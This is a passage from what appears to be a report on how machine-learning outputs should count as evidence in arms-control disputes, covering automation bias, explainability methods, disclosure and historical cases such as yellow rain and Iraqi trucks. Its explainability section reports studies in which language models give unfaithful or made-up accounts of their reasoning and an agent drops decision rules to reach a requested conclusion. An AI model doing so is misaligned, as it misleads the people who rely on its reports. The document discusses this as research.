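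Automation bias can also affect an assessment after an analyst has looked carefully at the image. In the case of the nuclear research centre whose satellite images scored 0.94, the analyst confirms that there is a new building and searches for records that might connect it with secret work. The search turns up an order for vacuum pumps, a job advertisement for a chemist and a paper on uranium compounds.

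Large research centres produce records like these all the time. If an analyst checks 20 kinds of record at an innocent site, and each has a 10 per cent chance of containing something suspicious, the chance that at least one will is 88 per cent. The pumps are therefore weak evidence unless the analyst also reports how many searches found nothing, and whether similar centres buy the same pumps.

A language model can make this one-sided search faster. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) had AI agents repeatedly analyse the same data on immigration and social policy. When the researchers told one agent, Claude Code, to look for confirmation, the share of its verdicts that supported the hypothesis rose from 10 to 90 per cent. Its statistical estimates barely changed, and it reached the new verdicts mostly by leaving out the rule for deciding what counted as support.

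Choosing a more capable model may not help. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading language models on artificial data with known answers. The models most likely to be right under neutral instructions were often the easiest to push towards a desired conclusion.

The analyst at the research centre now writes that "imagery and procurement records indicate undeclared nuclear construction". The report leaves out the model's score of 0.94 because the analyst has seen the building and a reader could do little with the number. Months later, an official receives the report and a list of the model's alarms, and concludes that two sources point to the same site. Both began with the same pair of images, so the official is counting one alarm twice.

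Rewriting a report with a language model could make its origins even harder to trace. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), the computer scientist Morteza Dehghani warns that these models remove signs of who wrote a text, which readers need to judge it.

American intelligence agencies already have a standard that could help: analysts must distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. McMahon (2024), a US government intelligence analyst, lists it among the rules that AI would have to meet. An anomaly score fits this standard awkwardly because it is neither an observation nor an analyst's judgement. The safest course is to record the score separately, with the image, the model version and the threshold, and to mark any later evidence that analysts found only because the score raised an alarm. An official who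 sees the alarm on another list can then recognise it as the same one.

### Which remedies work?

The easiest remedy is to warn analysts that the model makes mistakes, and in the Sandia experiments a general warning helped somewhat. Specific warnings did little. People told to watch for targets the model had missed found no more of them than other participants did. Telling people that correctly identifying images without a T was the most important part of the task worked better. With a model that was right 70 per cent of the time, this group found 51 per cent of the missed targets, compared with 28 per cent for people told that all images mattered equally. They apparently searched the unmarked images more thoroughly. CTBTO analysts do something similar when they scan for seismic events missing from the automatic list.

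Analysts could also read the data and write down a judgement before they see the score. Horowitz and Kahn's participants did this, and most kept their first answers, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show how much the order helped. A written first judgement would still let an inspectorate measure how often the score changed an analyst's mind, and whether the change was for the better. Doing this for every image would defeat the purpose of screening, so it makes most sense for the few alarms that might lead to an allegation.

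Blind second review goes further by giving the case to another analyst who knows neither the score nor the first analyst's conclusion. The experiments described above did not test it, but the reasoning is sound, since a score cannot sway an analyst who has not seen it. The reviewer must also receive some cases that raised no alarm, because otherwise receiving a file would reveal that the machine had flagged it.

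Blind review can also help find relevant events that the machine missed. If analysts checked a random sample of 300 events that a video tool had dismissed and found nothing relevant, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 of the dismissed events were relevant. Such a check would be a first step towards estimating a miss rate for the European inspectors' video tool, which does not have one.

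Showing the model's uncertainty should help people decide how much to rely on it. In the Sandia experiment with a model that was right only half the time, people who overestimated its accuracy correctly judged 67 per cent of the cases it got wrong, compared with 85 per cent for people who estimated its accuracy correctly. However, noticing more errors may be what gave the second group a better idea of how common they were. The uncertainty shown must also be realistic for the country under examination, or it will only make a misleading score look more careful.

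Explanations of how a model reached its output are less promising. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that such explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

Planted errors might keep reviewers alert. When the Sandia model was right 90 per cent of the time, people found 44 per cent of the targets it missed if two-thirds of its errors were false alarms, but 26 per cent if one-third were. Matzen and colleagues describe this only as a trend, and they cite earlier work in which frequent false alarms slowed people down and led them to make more mistakes when an alert was correct.

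An inspectorate should choose which test cases to plant based on what its analysts normally see. Where real violations are very rare, nearly all alarms are already false, and analysts may come to dismiss them by habit. Staged violations would test that habit better than extra false alarms. Inspectors using a highly accurate video tool may instead come to trust it by habit. Planting a few false alarms, or real events with the flag removed, would show whether they still check the tool's output. Staff would have to remove every planted case before it could reach a state's file.

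American analytic standards also require analysts to consider alternative explanations. Writing these down would address the one-sided search at the research centre, because the analyst would have to describe what the site should look like if the new building were an ordinary laboratory and then look for that evidence too. None of the experiments above measured whether writing down alternatives reduces automation bias.

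## What can an accused state demand to see?

An accused state has more reason than anyone to look for mistakes in the evidence against it, but it can find them only if it sees that evidence. Suppose a government accuses a state of building a secret nuclear reactor after a classifier labelled a satellite image of a riverside site "reactor, 0.92". The state replies that the site is a fertiliser plant. It could make four demands:

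- the raw data, here the satellite image
- the reason the model gave this label
- the model's error record, including the kinds of site it gets wrong
- the chance to repeat the analysis

If a model mistook a fertiliser plant for a reactor, the accused state's engineers could use the image to point out the ammonia tanks. The finding might be based on a feature that reactors and fertiliser plants share, and the model's error record might include many other fertiliser plants. Repeating the analysis would show whether the accuser ran the model properly and reported the result honestly.

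### What treaties already grant

| | Raw data | Reason for the output | Error record | Repeating the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty, once in force | Yes | Analysis techniques, on request | Reports on overall performance | Possible with the data and techniques |
| Chemical weapons inspections | Copies, on request | Laboratories' equipment and methods | No explicit right | The state may keep part of each sample |
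| IAEA model agreement, paragraph 90 | Results and conclusions only | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| A government's own accusation | Up to the accuser | Up to the accuser | Up to the accuser | Up to the accuser |

The test-ban treaty grants the broadest access. Article IV of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) requires the treaty's staff to give all members the raw and processed data from its sensors, and to share their analysis techniques with any member that asks. That would presumably cover NET-VISA, the machine-learning software that lists seismic events, although "techniques" could mean either the working program or only a description of it.

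These duties don't cover a government's own satellites and sensors. A government that requests an on-site inspection must submit "all data upon which the request is based", but it could argue that "data" includes images but not classifiers. It doesn't have to submit anything if it makes its accusation at a press conference instead.

The accused state would also have little time. It must answer the Director-General's questions about an inspection request within 72 hours, and the Executive Council votes within 96 hours of receiving the request. A state may be able to find a mine's blasting records in three days, but it could hardly test an unfamiliar neural network. The deadline is still reasonable, because the Council is voting only on whether to inspect.

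Chemical weapons inspections give the inspected state more practical rights. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the state may watch all the inspectors' work and keep part of every sample, which it can test itself if it disputes a result. If samples leave the country, at least two designated laboratories must analyse them, and the inspection report must describe the laboratories' equipment and methods in detail. The state receives the preliminary findings in writing, and the inspectors attach its written comments, if any, to the final report.

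The IAEA promises less. Paragraph 90 of its model safeguards agreement requires it to tell a state the results of inspections and the conclusions it has drawn. The additional protocol has a similar rule and also gives the state an opportunity to answer questions, according to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a summary by the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Neither provision refers to software. If a model had picked out the riverside site, the agency could ask about the building without revealing the model's role. A state might therefore come to suspect a hidden algorithm, as critics did after the 2025 finding against Iran.

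### Four ways to explain a label

A modern image classifier combines the values of thousands of pixels using millions of learned numbers, called weights. Nobody can tell from those weights why it labeled an image "reactor", so researchers have developed indirect methods of finding out.

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of the image that most influenced the label. The simplest kind measures how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker:

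E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image, S is the score for "reactor", and E is the resulting map. On the riverside image, the map might highlight the area around a large cooling tower. That would show which part of the image the model was sensitive to, but not whether it was responding to the tower's shape, its shadow or the steam above it.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the label. An analyst could edit the tower out of the image and run the classifier again. If the score fell from 0.92 to 0.38, the analyst could report that the label would no longer be "reactor" without the tower. This is easier to understand than a heat map, but several different edits might have the same effect. Erasing the tower may also leave a patch of ground unlike anything in the training data, which might itself lower the score.

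The accused state can also ask to see the training images that the model treats as most similar to the disputed image. If the five closest all show reactors with cooling towers beside rivers, the state can ask how many fertiliser plants the developers included in the training data. Seeing these images can also expose labelling errors. But the accuser may have obtained the images secretly, and a site's resemblance to reactors doesn't prove that it is one.

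The last option is to use a model simple enough to read in the first place. One could add up points for visible features and convert the total to a probability:

total = −4 + 3 (cooling tower) + 1.5 (double fence) + 1 (water intake) + 1 (high-voltage line)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A site with all four features has a total of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92. Without the tower, the total is −0.5 and the probability 0.38. The state can see the whole argument and dispute any part of it, for example by asking why a tower is worth 3 points when many factories have one. Linear models like this one and decision trees are easier to explain than neural networks, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) notes.

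If a neural network finds the tower in the image, part of the system is still opaque, but that part is smaller, and a person can check for a tower much more easily than for a reactor. The experts at the IAEA's 2025 workshop suggested smaller, more transparent models for sorting and finding documents. For satellite images, they recommended benchmarks that reproduce safeguards conditions.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

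A heat map that highlights the cooling tower looks convincing because an expert would look there too. In 2018, researchers at Google and Berkeley found that some heat maps look just as sensible when the model has learned nothing.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another. This destroyed what the models had learned, so a map that explained their decisions should have changed completely. Simple gradient maps, like the one in the formula above, did change, as did maps from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing influence back through the network, hardly changed.

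Two other methods had mixed results. For a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible in the heat map after much of the network had been randomized, even though the map's positive and negative values no longer matched those of the original map. The researchers also found that some heat maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained model.

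A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the wrong labels but could only guess on new images. Some methods still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had recognised it. A treaty analyst could likewise think a network had recognised a cooling tower when the map outlined it only because towers have sharp edges.

Later studies cast doubt on the list of good and bad methods. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Guided Backpropagation passed a version of the weight test on chest X-rays. A method passed if randomising the model changed its map more than switching to a different patient's X-ray typically would. Chest X-rays look much alike, so this standard may have been easy to meet. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites work by Yona and Greenfeld showing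 that the weight test's results depend on the data and advising researchers not to rely on it alone to compare methods.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a classifier designed so that people can trace its decision to individual patches of the image, and randomising the weights changed the maps substantially. An accuser who wants to show a heat map should run the test on its own model and its own satellite images. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that passing is a minimum requirement. A map can depend on the model and still explain the model's decision poorly.

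### When a language model gives its reasons

Newer models that accept both images and text can generate written explanations for their answers. One might describe the tower, the steam and the fence and conclude that the site is a reactor. This reads like an analyst's report, but the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information in the question affects the answer through the written reasoning. If some of that information affects the answer directly, the reasoning is unfaithful, and the written reasons can look plausible without representing how the model reached its answer.

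To test whether a model's explanation leaves out something that influenced its answer, researchers put a hint in the question and check whether the model uses the hint and mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it. In treaty work, the hint might be a file named "suspected reactor" or a note that the image came from an intelligence tip. Either could push the model towards the label "reactor", while its written explanation mentions only the cooling tower. The accused state would then spend its effort rebutting a reason that had little to do with the label.

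The reasons a model gives for its answer can also be made up. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites a study in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced the internal computation of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model's output was a plausible but made-up chain of reasoning for an answer it had been given.

The evidence is mixed. Written reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, as in a long calculation. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found three models trained to reason at length substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the study used only one type of hint and one multiple-choice exam. Recognising a cooling tower probably takes little written reasoning, so a model's stated reasons for identifying one deserve less trust.

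Checking a model's internal states for signs of unfaithful reasoning might eventually help. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares those states with the model's written reasoning, on the hypothesis that faithful and unfaithful answers develop differently. The accused state could do this itself only if the accuser gave it access to the model's internals.

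### Why the label is not the event

Even a perfectly faithful explanation would only establish why the model labelled the image "reactor". If the model did respond to the cooling tower, the tower may be real and still belong to a fertiliser plant. To establish a violation, the accuser has to show with other evidence that there is a reactor on the site and that the state had a duty to declare it.

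Explanations are much better at weakening an accusation than at supporting one. If the heat map highlights a patch of snow or a caption in the corner of the image, the alarm loses most of its value as evidence. A heat map that highlights the tower shows only that the model relied on a relevant part of the image.

The accused state can also use an explanation to ask for an error rate measured on sites like its own. Suppose the classifier has an overall likelihood ratio of 95, as in the earlier examples, and the explanation shows that the cooling tower mattered. The state asks for a test on 200 ordinary fertiliser plants with cooling towers, and the classifier flags 40 of them. The false-positive rate for this kind of site is 20 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and the likelihood ratio is less than 5. A government that put the chance of a secret reactor at 10 per cent before the alarm should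 now put it at about 35 per cent, compared with 91 per cent using the overall rate.

### Should a charge require an explanation?

The best argument for requiring an explanation is that an accused state has to answer a finding about a single case, which an error rate calculated over many cases can't settle. A classifier that is right 99 times in 100 may still be wrong in this case, for a reason anyone could see if they knew where to look. The test data may also hide a flaw in the model. If every reactor in the data had a cooling tower and hardly any other sites did, the model would pass its test by detecting towers, and only an explanation or a more varied test would reveal the problem.

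The argument for disclosure is also political. In their study of very small nuclear tests, de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues write that verification should allow a conclusion with "a satisfying level of confidence for all parties". A state that receives only a score has no reason to feel such confidence, and neutral governments may sympathise with it.

Opponents can reply that an unreliable explanation is worse than none. It can make a wrong label more persuasive, and the accused state may waste its only chance to reply by rebutting a reason the model did not use. A strict requirement to explain findings might also push inspectorates towards simpler models that miss more violations. On this view, a finding should be judged by whether the model works and whether independent evidence agrees with it. The experts at the IAEA workshop leaned towards this view, accepting that AI may not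 always be fully explainable and calling for rigorous validation.

Tested accuracy is hard to rely on because violations are too rare to test on and error rates can change from one country to another. Independent confirmation avoids both problems. It hardly matters why the classifier flagged the riverside site if inspectors find reactor fuel there. But if they can't get in and nobody has any other evidence, even an excellent heat map will not make up for the lack of confirmation.

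A reasonable rule would require the accuser to name something physical that the state can respond to, such as the tower or the heat in the river, and to have evidence for it apart from the model's label. The accuser would not have to explain the model's whole computation, and most accusers with a sound case should be able to meet this requirement.

### What disclosure gives away

An honest accuser may still have good reasons to refuse. The image can reveal the resolution of the accuser's satellites and when they pass overhead. The error record could show which kinds of secret site the model tends to miss. A counterfactual could help the accused state cheat, because a state that learns the label depends on the cooling tower will know what to hide next time. With a copy of the model, it could test disguises until the label changed.

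War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, an article about monitoring AI development, describes the same conflict more generally. Each added assurance may expose valuable information, and limiting the exposure leaves uncertainty. The accused state also has secrets. To prove that the site makes fertiliser, it might have to give outsiders access to a plant that also supplies its army with explosives.

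When an accuser keeps its evidence secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it is protecting a good source or hiding a weak case. The accuser can often reduce this problem by releasing the least sensitive evidence first. A commercial satellite image of the site would show the tower without revealing anything about a spy satellite. The accuser could also release an old version of a model it has replaced, though a state might learn from it how to evade the new one.

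### Four ways round the dilemma

A neutral laboratory could examine the model and the image in confidence and give both sides only its results. The OPCW's designated laboratories for chemical samples are a useful precedent. They must take part in proficiency tests to keep their status, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a model United Nations conference. A laboratory for machine-learning evidence could prove its competence in the same way, by analysing images whose contents only the test organisers knew.

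Running the same model on the same image would reveal mistakes and dishonesty in the accuser's account, but it would repeat any error in the model. The laboratory should therefore also train new versions. Sara Al-Sayed, who has studied machine learning and satellite images at the Union of Concerned Scientists, pointed out in WIRED in February 2026 that randomness enters at each stage from the data to the output. For example, developers usually start training from random weights and show the model its examples in random order. If 19 of 20 retrained versions label the site "reactor", chance in training is not the main explanation. If only 11 do, the original label depended largely on chance. Even agreement among all 20 would not rule out a flaw in their shared training images.

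Both sides could instead agree on a test set. The accuser would contribute known reactors, and the accused state would contribute ordinary plants from its own territory, including any that it thinks the model will get wrong. A neutral party would hold the images so that developers could not train on them. If the model flagged none of 300 innocent sites, its false-positive rate for sites like these would probably be below 1 per cent. Each side would try to choose images that suited it, so the two sides would do better to agree on selection rules before any dispute. The test would also be a poor measure of the model's sensitivity in the accused country, because a state hiding a reactor would not offer a picture of it.

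Sealing the model in advance addresses a different risk, that the accuser adjusts it until it gives the desired answer. Before using the model, the accuser would calculate a cryptographic hash of it, a short string that serves as a fingerprint, and deposit the hash with a neutral party. Changing even one weight would produce a different hash. The accuser could keep the model secret and later let an auditor confirm that the model it used matches the deposited hash. Chemical weapons inspectors already accept a similar check on their instruments. The inspected state may check that each instrument matches its approved description and carries authentication, and may exclude any that does not.

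The fingerprint must also cover the threshold and the software that prepares the images, since changing either can change the result. A fingerprint does not stop an accuser from depositing many models and mentioning only one. Each extra model adds another chance of a false alarm at an innocent site, just as repeated weekly checks do. To address this, the accuser would have to register every model and log every image analysed, though a sealed model could still be consistently wrong.

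The fourth remedy is for the accuser to rebuild its case from evidence that doesn't depend on a model. Analysts would use the classifier only to decide where to look. The accuser could then present commercial images of the construction, measurements of warm water entering the river, shipping records and, if inspectors gain access, environmental samples. The accused state could answer each item, and the accuser could keep its classifier secret. The accuser should still disclose that it found the site by screening thousands of sites, because a search that large will turn up some innocent ones that look suspicious.

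This is the best of the four remedies for most charges, because it provides new evidence about the site, while the other three mainly test the model. A neutral laboratory and a sealed model are useful additions when there is little other evidence or the accused state alleges manipulation. An agreed test set is most useful to an inspectorate that expects to use the same model for years.

Rebuilding the case without a model won't work when interpreting the evidence requires one. In the method that de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues propose for very small nuclear tests, a state could check the gamma-ray measurements itself, but only a trained model can turn dozens of ratios into an estimate of the explosion's size. The parties would have to agree on the model and the simulations behind it before inspectors took any measurements. The inspected state could then strengthen its defence by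 disclosing how much plutonium it had used and how thick the vessel was, which the researchers expect would make the method more accurate.

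## When did contested technical evidence mislead, and when did it hold?

Accused states have contested technical evidence for decades, and in a few cases later tests showed how accurate it was. Five of these disputes left enough of a record to follow from the first signal to the outcome. The evidence misled the accusers in two cases and held up in two others. In the remaining case, the accused state had an innocent explanation for most of the evidence, although it had broken its obligations in other ways. None of the accusers used modern machine learning. All five cases are famous, so they cannot show how often technical evidence is wrong.

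### Yellow rain

From the mid-1970s, refugees from Laos told Western officials that aircraft were spraying their villages with a yellow liquid that fell like rain, made people ill and killed some. Most of the refugees were Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had recruited to fight communist forces. Soldiers in Cambodia made similar claims. Both groups handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots a few millimetres wide. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist at a US military intelligence centre, noticed that the reported symptoms resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, a family of toxins that moulds produce. That year a laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported finding three of these toxins on plant fragments from Cambodia and none on a comparison sample from outside the supposed attack area.

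On 13 September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare by the Soviet Union and its allies. Tucker (2001) points out in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* that this amounted to accusing Moscow of violating both the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Two State Department reports in 1982 listed about 400 alleged attacks.

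The rival explanation began in January 1982, when a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defence laboratory, examined a sample under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Other laboratories found the same in at least 100 samples. American officials fitted the pollen into their theory. Watson told reporters that it helped to keep the toxins in victims' lungs and called the weapon "a very clever, clever mixture". In April 1983, critics of the charge described the spots to Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, and he concluded that they were bee droppings. Chinese scientists had published the same explanation in 1977, after villagers in Jiangsu province saw a "yellow rain" that some took for poison from aircraft.

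In *The Yellow Rain Affair* (2008), Meselson and Robinson, both leading critics of the American charge, describe how scientists tested the idea. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and that no two spots had the same mixture, even on one leaf. Neither finding fits a weapon made in the Soviet Union. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert watched honeybees near Chiang Mai drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. The bees flew too high to see easily. Investigators also showed bee droppings to refugees who said they had witnessed attacks, and the refugees identified the droppings as the poison.

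Other laboratories could not reproduce the toxin findings. A US Army laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 environmental samples. British, Swedish and French defence laboratories found none either. The US Army and British laboratories also could not confirm the Minnesota laboratory's highest reading, 143 parts per million, in their own portions of the same sample. The Minnesota laboratory had worked with much larger amounts of the same toxins for years, so traces left on its equipment might have contaminated the samples.

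The State Department had said that the toxins appeared only in samples from alleged attacks. In 1987 a US military intelligence analyst counted 24 positives, or 16 per cent, in Minnesota's results for 146 control subjects. Among about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims, nearly 40 per cent had been positive. If every alleged victim had been poisoned, a positive result would have had a likelihood ratio of only about 2.4. It would have raised a 10 per cent chance that someone had been poisoned to about 21 per cent.

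In a secret February 1982 estimate, US intelligence agencies conceded that their evidence of the Soviet role was not scientific proof, but found the case "thoroughly convincing". Testimony, symptoms and samples seemed to agree, but they were not independent because they came largely from the same refugees. In the Army's 1979 interviews, interpreters had chosen only people who claimed to have seen attacks, and the second question, "Where were you when it happened?", presupposed that an attack had taken place.

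A joint team from the State and Defense Departments checked accounts of attacks more carefully from 1983 to 1986. One man had earlier said he saw an attack "with his own eyes", but now said others had told him about it. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly happened, and had never seen one.

Tucker considers the affair less settled than Meselson and Robinson do, and describes the best argument for the original findings, which is that the government laboratories mostly tested samples that Minnesota had not, after months of storage. A US Navy researcher found that trichothecenes disappear from the surface of a leaf in less than a week. But if they break down that fast, Minnesota's own results become harder to believe, because its highest reading came from a sample it received seven months after the alleged attack. Blood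 samples have a similar problem. Refugees usually gave them weeks after the alleged exposure, but experiments on monkeys suggested that the toxin's main breakdown product is useful as evidence in blood for only about six hours.

The United States never withdrew the charge. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) note in *Yellow Rain* that the administration was still repeating it in that year's report to Congress on Soviet noncompliance. The joint team's doubts became known only after outsiders obtained its telegrams under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials who distrusted Moscow were right, because the Soviet Union did have a huge secret biological weapons programme, but this evidence against it was poor.

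### Trucks in Iraq

American analysts saw "Samarra-type" tanker trucks in satellite images of suspected chemical weapons facilities in Iraq. They took the trucks for decontamination vehicles standing by in case of a leak. Activity at these sites also appeared to increase in 2002. From the trucks and the related activity, the analysts judged that Iraq had restarted its chemical weapons programme.

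On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the United Nations Security Council satellite images of an Iraqi ammunition depot. He pointed to a decontamination vehicle beside one of the bunkers as a sign of chemical weapons.

Both observations had ordinary explanations. A tanker truck can carry water for fighting fires, which any ammunition depot might need. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors then working in Iraq, told the Council nine days after Powell's speech that the reported movement of munitions at the depot could just as easily have been routine. Activity could have appeared to increase because the United States was photographing the sites by satellite more often.

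Suppose a tanker truck is parked at a depot one day in ten. If there are 10 images of the depot one year and 30 the next, the truck will appear on average once in the first year and three times in the second. An analyst who counts sightings will report that activity has tripled, although nothing at the depot has changed. Dividing sightings by images gives 10 per cent in both years.

After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team of weapons experts, could search the country and settle the question. It found no substantial chemical weapons stockpiles and no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production after 1991, according to the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to investigate the intelligence failure. The commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), whose findings OnTheIssues reprints, also found that analysts studying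 the imagery had relied too heavily on the trucks and had not realised that the apparent increase in activity might have come from more frequent imaging.

A similar effect may have shaped the reports of yellow rain. American officials argued that reported attacks fell in 1983 because Moscow had given in to pressure. Meselson and his colleagues replied that refugees would have reported attacks and handed in samples mainly when American officials were in the camps asking about them.

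Analysts had also expected to find weapons in Iraq. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* quotes the intelligence agencies telling Congress in 1999 that they had no direct evidence Iraq had rebuilt its programmes since the American and British air strikes of December 1998, but considered it likely because of the country's past behaviour. If an analyst is already 80 per cent confident that a site holds chemical weapons, and a truck is only 1.2 times as likely to appear at such a site as at an ordinary depot, seeing the truck should raise that confidence to just 83 per cent, nearly all of which would still come from the earlier belief.

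The charge helped to justify a war, though the trucks were only one part of the case against Iraq, which also relied on human sources and on evidence about nuclear and biological weapons. A modern object detector would not have prevented this error. Even if it had found every truck in every image, analysts would still have needed to know what the trucks were for and how often the satellites had taken images.

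### Enriched uranium in Iran

In 2003 IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at Iranian centrifuge sites and sent the cloths to laboratories. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Iran said its centrifuges had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 per cent uranium-235, compared with 0.7 per cent in natural uranium. The laboratories found particles of both highly enriched and low-enriched uranium, of types missing from Iran's declared inventory. The IAEA told its Board in 2005 that these findings called into question whether Iran had declared all its enrichment work.

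The United States alleged that Iran had made the material itself. Iran answered that the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts it had bought abroad. This explanation was convenient but plausible, because a part from a working enrichment plant can carry particles for years.

Both explanations predicted particles in Iran, so more samples from there could not easily have settled the question. A better test was to examine parts from the same supplier that had never been in Iran. If they carried the same kinds of particles, the contamination had probably begun before Iran's parts were shipped. Goldschmidt (2005), then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, told the Board that the agency had received such components from another member state on 21 May. That state was Pakistan, where the parts had originated.

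The test results mostly supported Iran. In August 2005, the Associated Press' *Nuclear agency tests support Iranian claims* reported, citing an unnamed Western diplomat, that the tests had traced the highly enriched particles to the imported equipment. The IAEA's director general was more guarded in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*. He credited Pakistan with active cooperation and said the results tended "on balance" to support Iran's account of most of the highly enriched uranium.

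In November 2005 the IAEA (2005) was still trying to find the source of the low-enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones. Samples from a foreign warehouse where the parts had reportedly been stored before shipment showed no nuclear material. The IAEA noted in 2006 that this had possible innocent explanations, since the premises had changed hands and been renovated. It had also sampled a centrifuge that another country had received from the same supply network, and the result again supported the explanation that the particles came from imported parts.

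Once inspectors knew that imported equipment had brought contamination into Iran, newly found uranium particles were harder to interpret. In 2006 diplomats told Agence France-Presse, in a story carried by the Mail & Guardian, about traces of highly enriched uranium from Lavizan-Shian, a site in Tehran that Iran had cleared of buildings and topsoil in 2004. The diplomats could not tell whether the particles were old contamination from imported equipment or something new. The same particles would have looked much more incriminating before anyone knew about the contaminated equipment.

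Iran was partly exonerated over the particles, but this did not clear it of noncompliance. The preface to the UK Foreign Office's *Iran Nuclear*, a collection of official documents, describes nuclear activities going back up to 18 years, many of which Iran had long failed to declare. The IAEA Board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005 because of failures like these. The explanation of the particles did not undermine that finding, because it did not depend on whether Iran had made the highly enriched uranium. The same explanation would have removed most of the support for a charge that Iran had secretly produced weapons-grade uranium.

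### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea declared its nuclear material to the IAEA in May 1992. It said it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the plutonium, the waste and the sealed "glove boxes" where workers handled the purified metal. The IAEA's laboratory in Austria and affiliated laboratories in Europe and the United States analysed the samples (Albright 1994, *North Korean Plutonium Production*).

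Some of the samples contained a natural clock. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, slowly decays into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the clock starts again at zero each time someone purifies plutonium. After t years:

A / P = e^(λt) − 1

Here A is the number of americium-241 atoms, P is the number of remaining plutonium-241 atoms, and λ is the decay rate, about 4.8 per cent a year. The formula ignores the much slower decay of americium. The ratio A/P reaches 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three, so laboratories can tell these ages apart.

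Americium in the North Korean plutonium samples indicated separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the samples should have had the same age. IPPNW (2023), an international physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, writes that the IAEA concluded there had been at least three operations. In principle, a mixture of plutonium from 1989 and 1991 could look like a sample from 1990, so the ages alone rule out a single operation but might be consistent with only two.

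The agency also found contradictions that did not depend on radioactive dating. The share of plutonium-240 differed between the waste and the declared plutonium, although both had supposedly come from the same fuel. The measurements also implied that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor, or at higher power, than North Korea had declared.

North Korea denied separating more plutonium. It said waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed for differences in how the reactor had irradiated its fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies. However, the explanations did not account for the glove-box measurements, and North Korea had few operating records to support its case.

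To test the explanations, inspectors asked to visit two sites where they suspected North Korea was hiding waste. US satellite photographs taken over several years suggested that workers had covered one site with earth and landscaped it. At the other, they seemed to have piled soil around the lower floor of a two-storey building, leaving only one storey visible. Inspectors had visited that building in September 1992, before they received this information, and had seen no sign of a basement. North Korea refused to let them return and take samples, objecting that the sites were military and that the IAEA was using another country's intelligence. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), officials replied that they could not ignore the new information because their own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration.

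On 1 April 1993 the IAEA Board found that North Korea was in noncompliance and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. The Director General had based the charge on North Korea's refusal of access, so the Board did not have to decide how much plutonium North Korea had hidden, which the samples could not show. The undeclared plutonium could have amounted to a few tens of grams if it came from a small research reactor, or several kilograms if it came from the larger reactor.

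Nobody has reconciled North Korea's declaration with the samples, so in that sense the evidence held, but the test that could have settled how much plutonium the country had never took place. North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal in June 1993. In spring 1994 it unloaded the larger reactor too quickly for inspectors to select the fuel rods that might have revealed the reactor's history. The CIA had by then concluded that the country might have enough plutonium for one or two weapons. Albright warned that such estimates could be too high, because no analyst wanted to be the one who had guessed too low. North Korea agreed to freeze its programme later in 1994. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, showed that the suspicion about its aims was justified, but could not establish how much plutonium it had in 1992.

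### CFC-11 from eastern China

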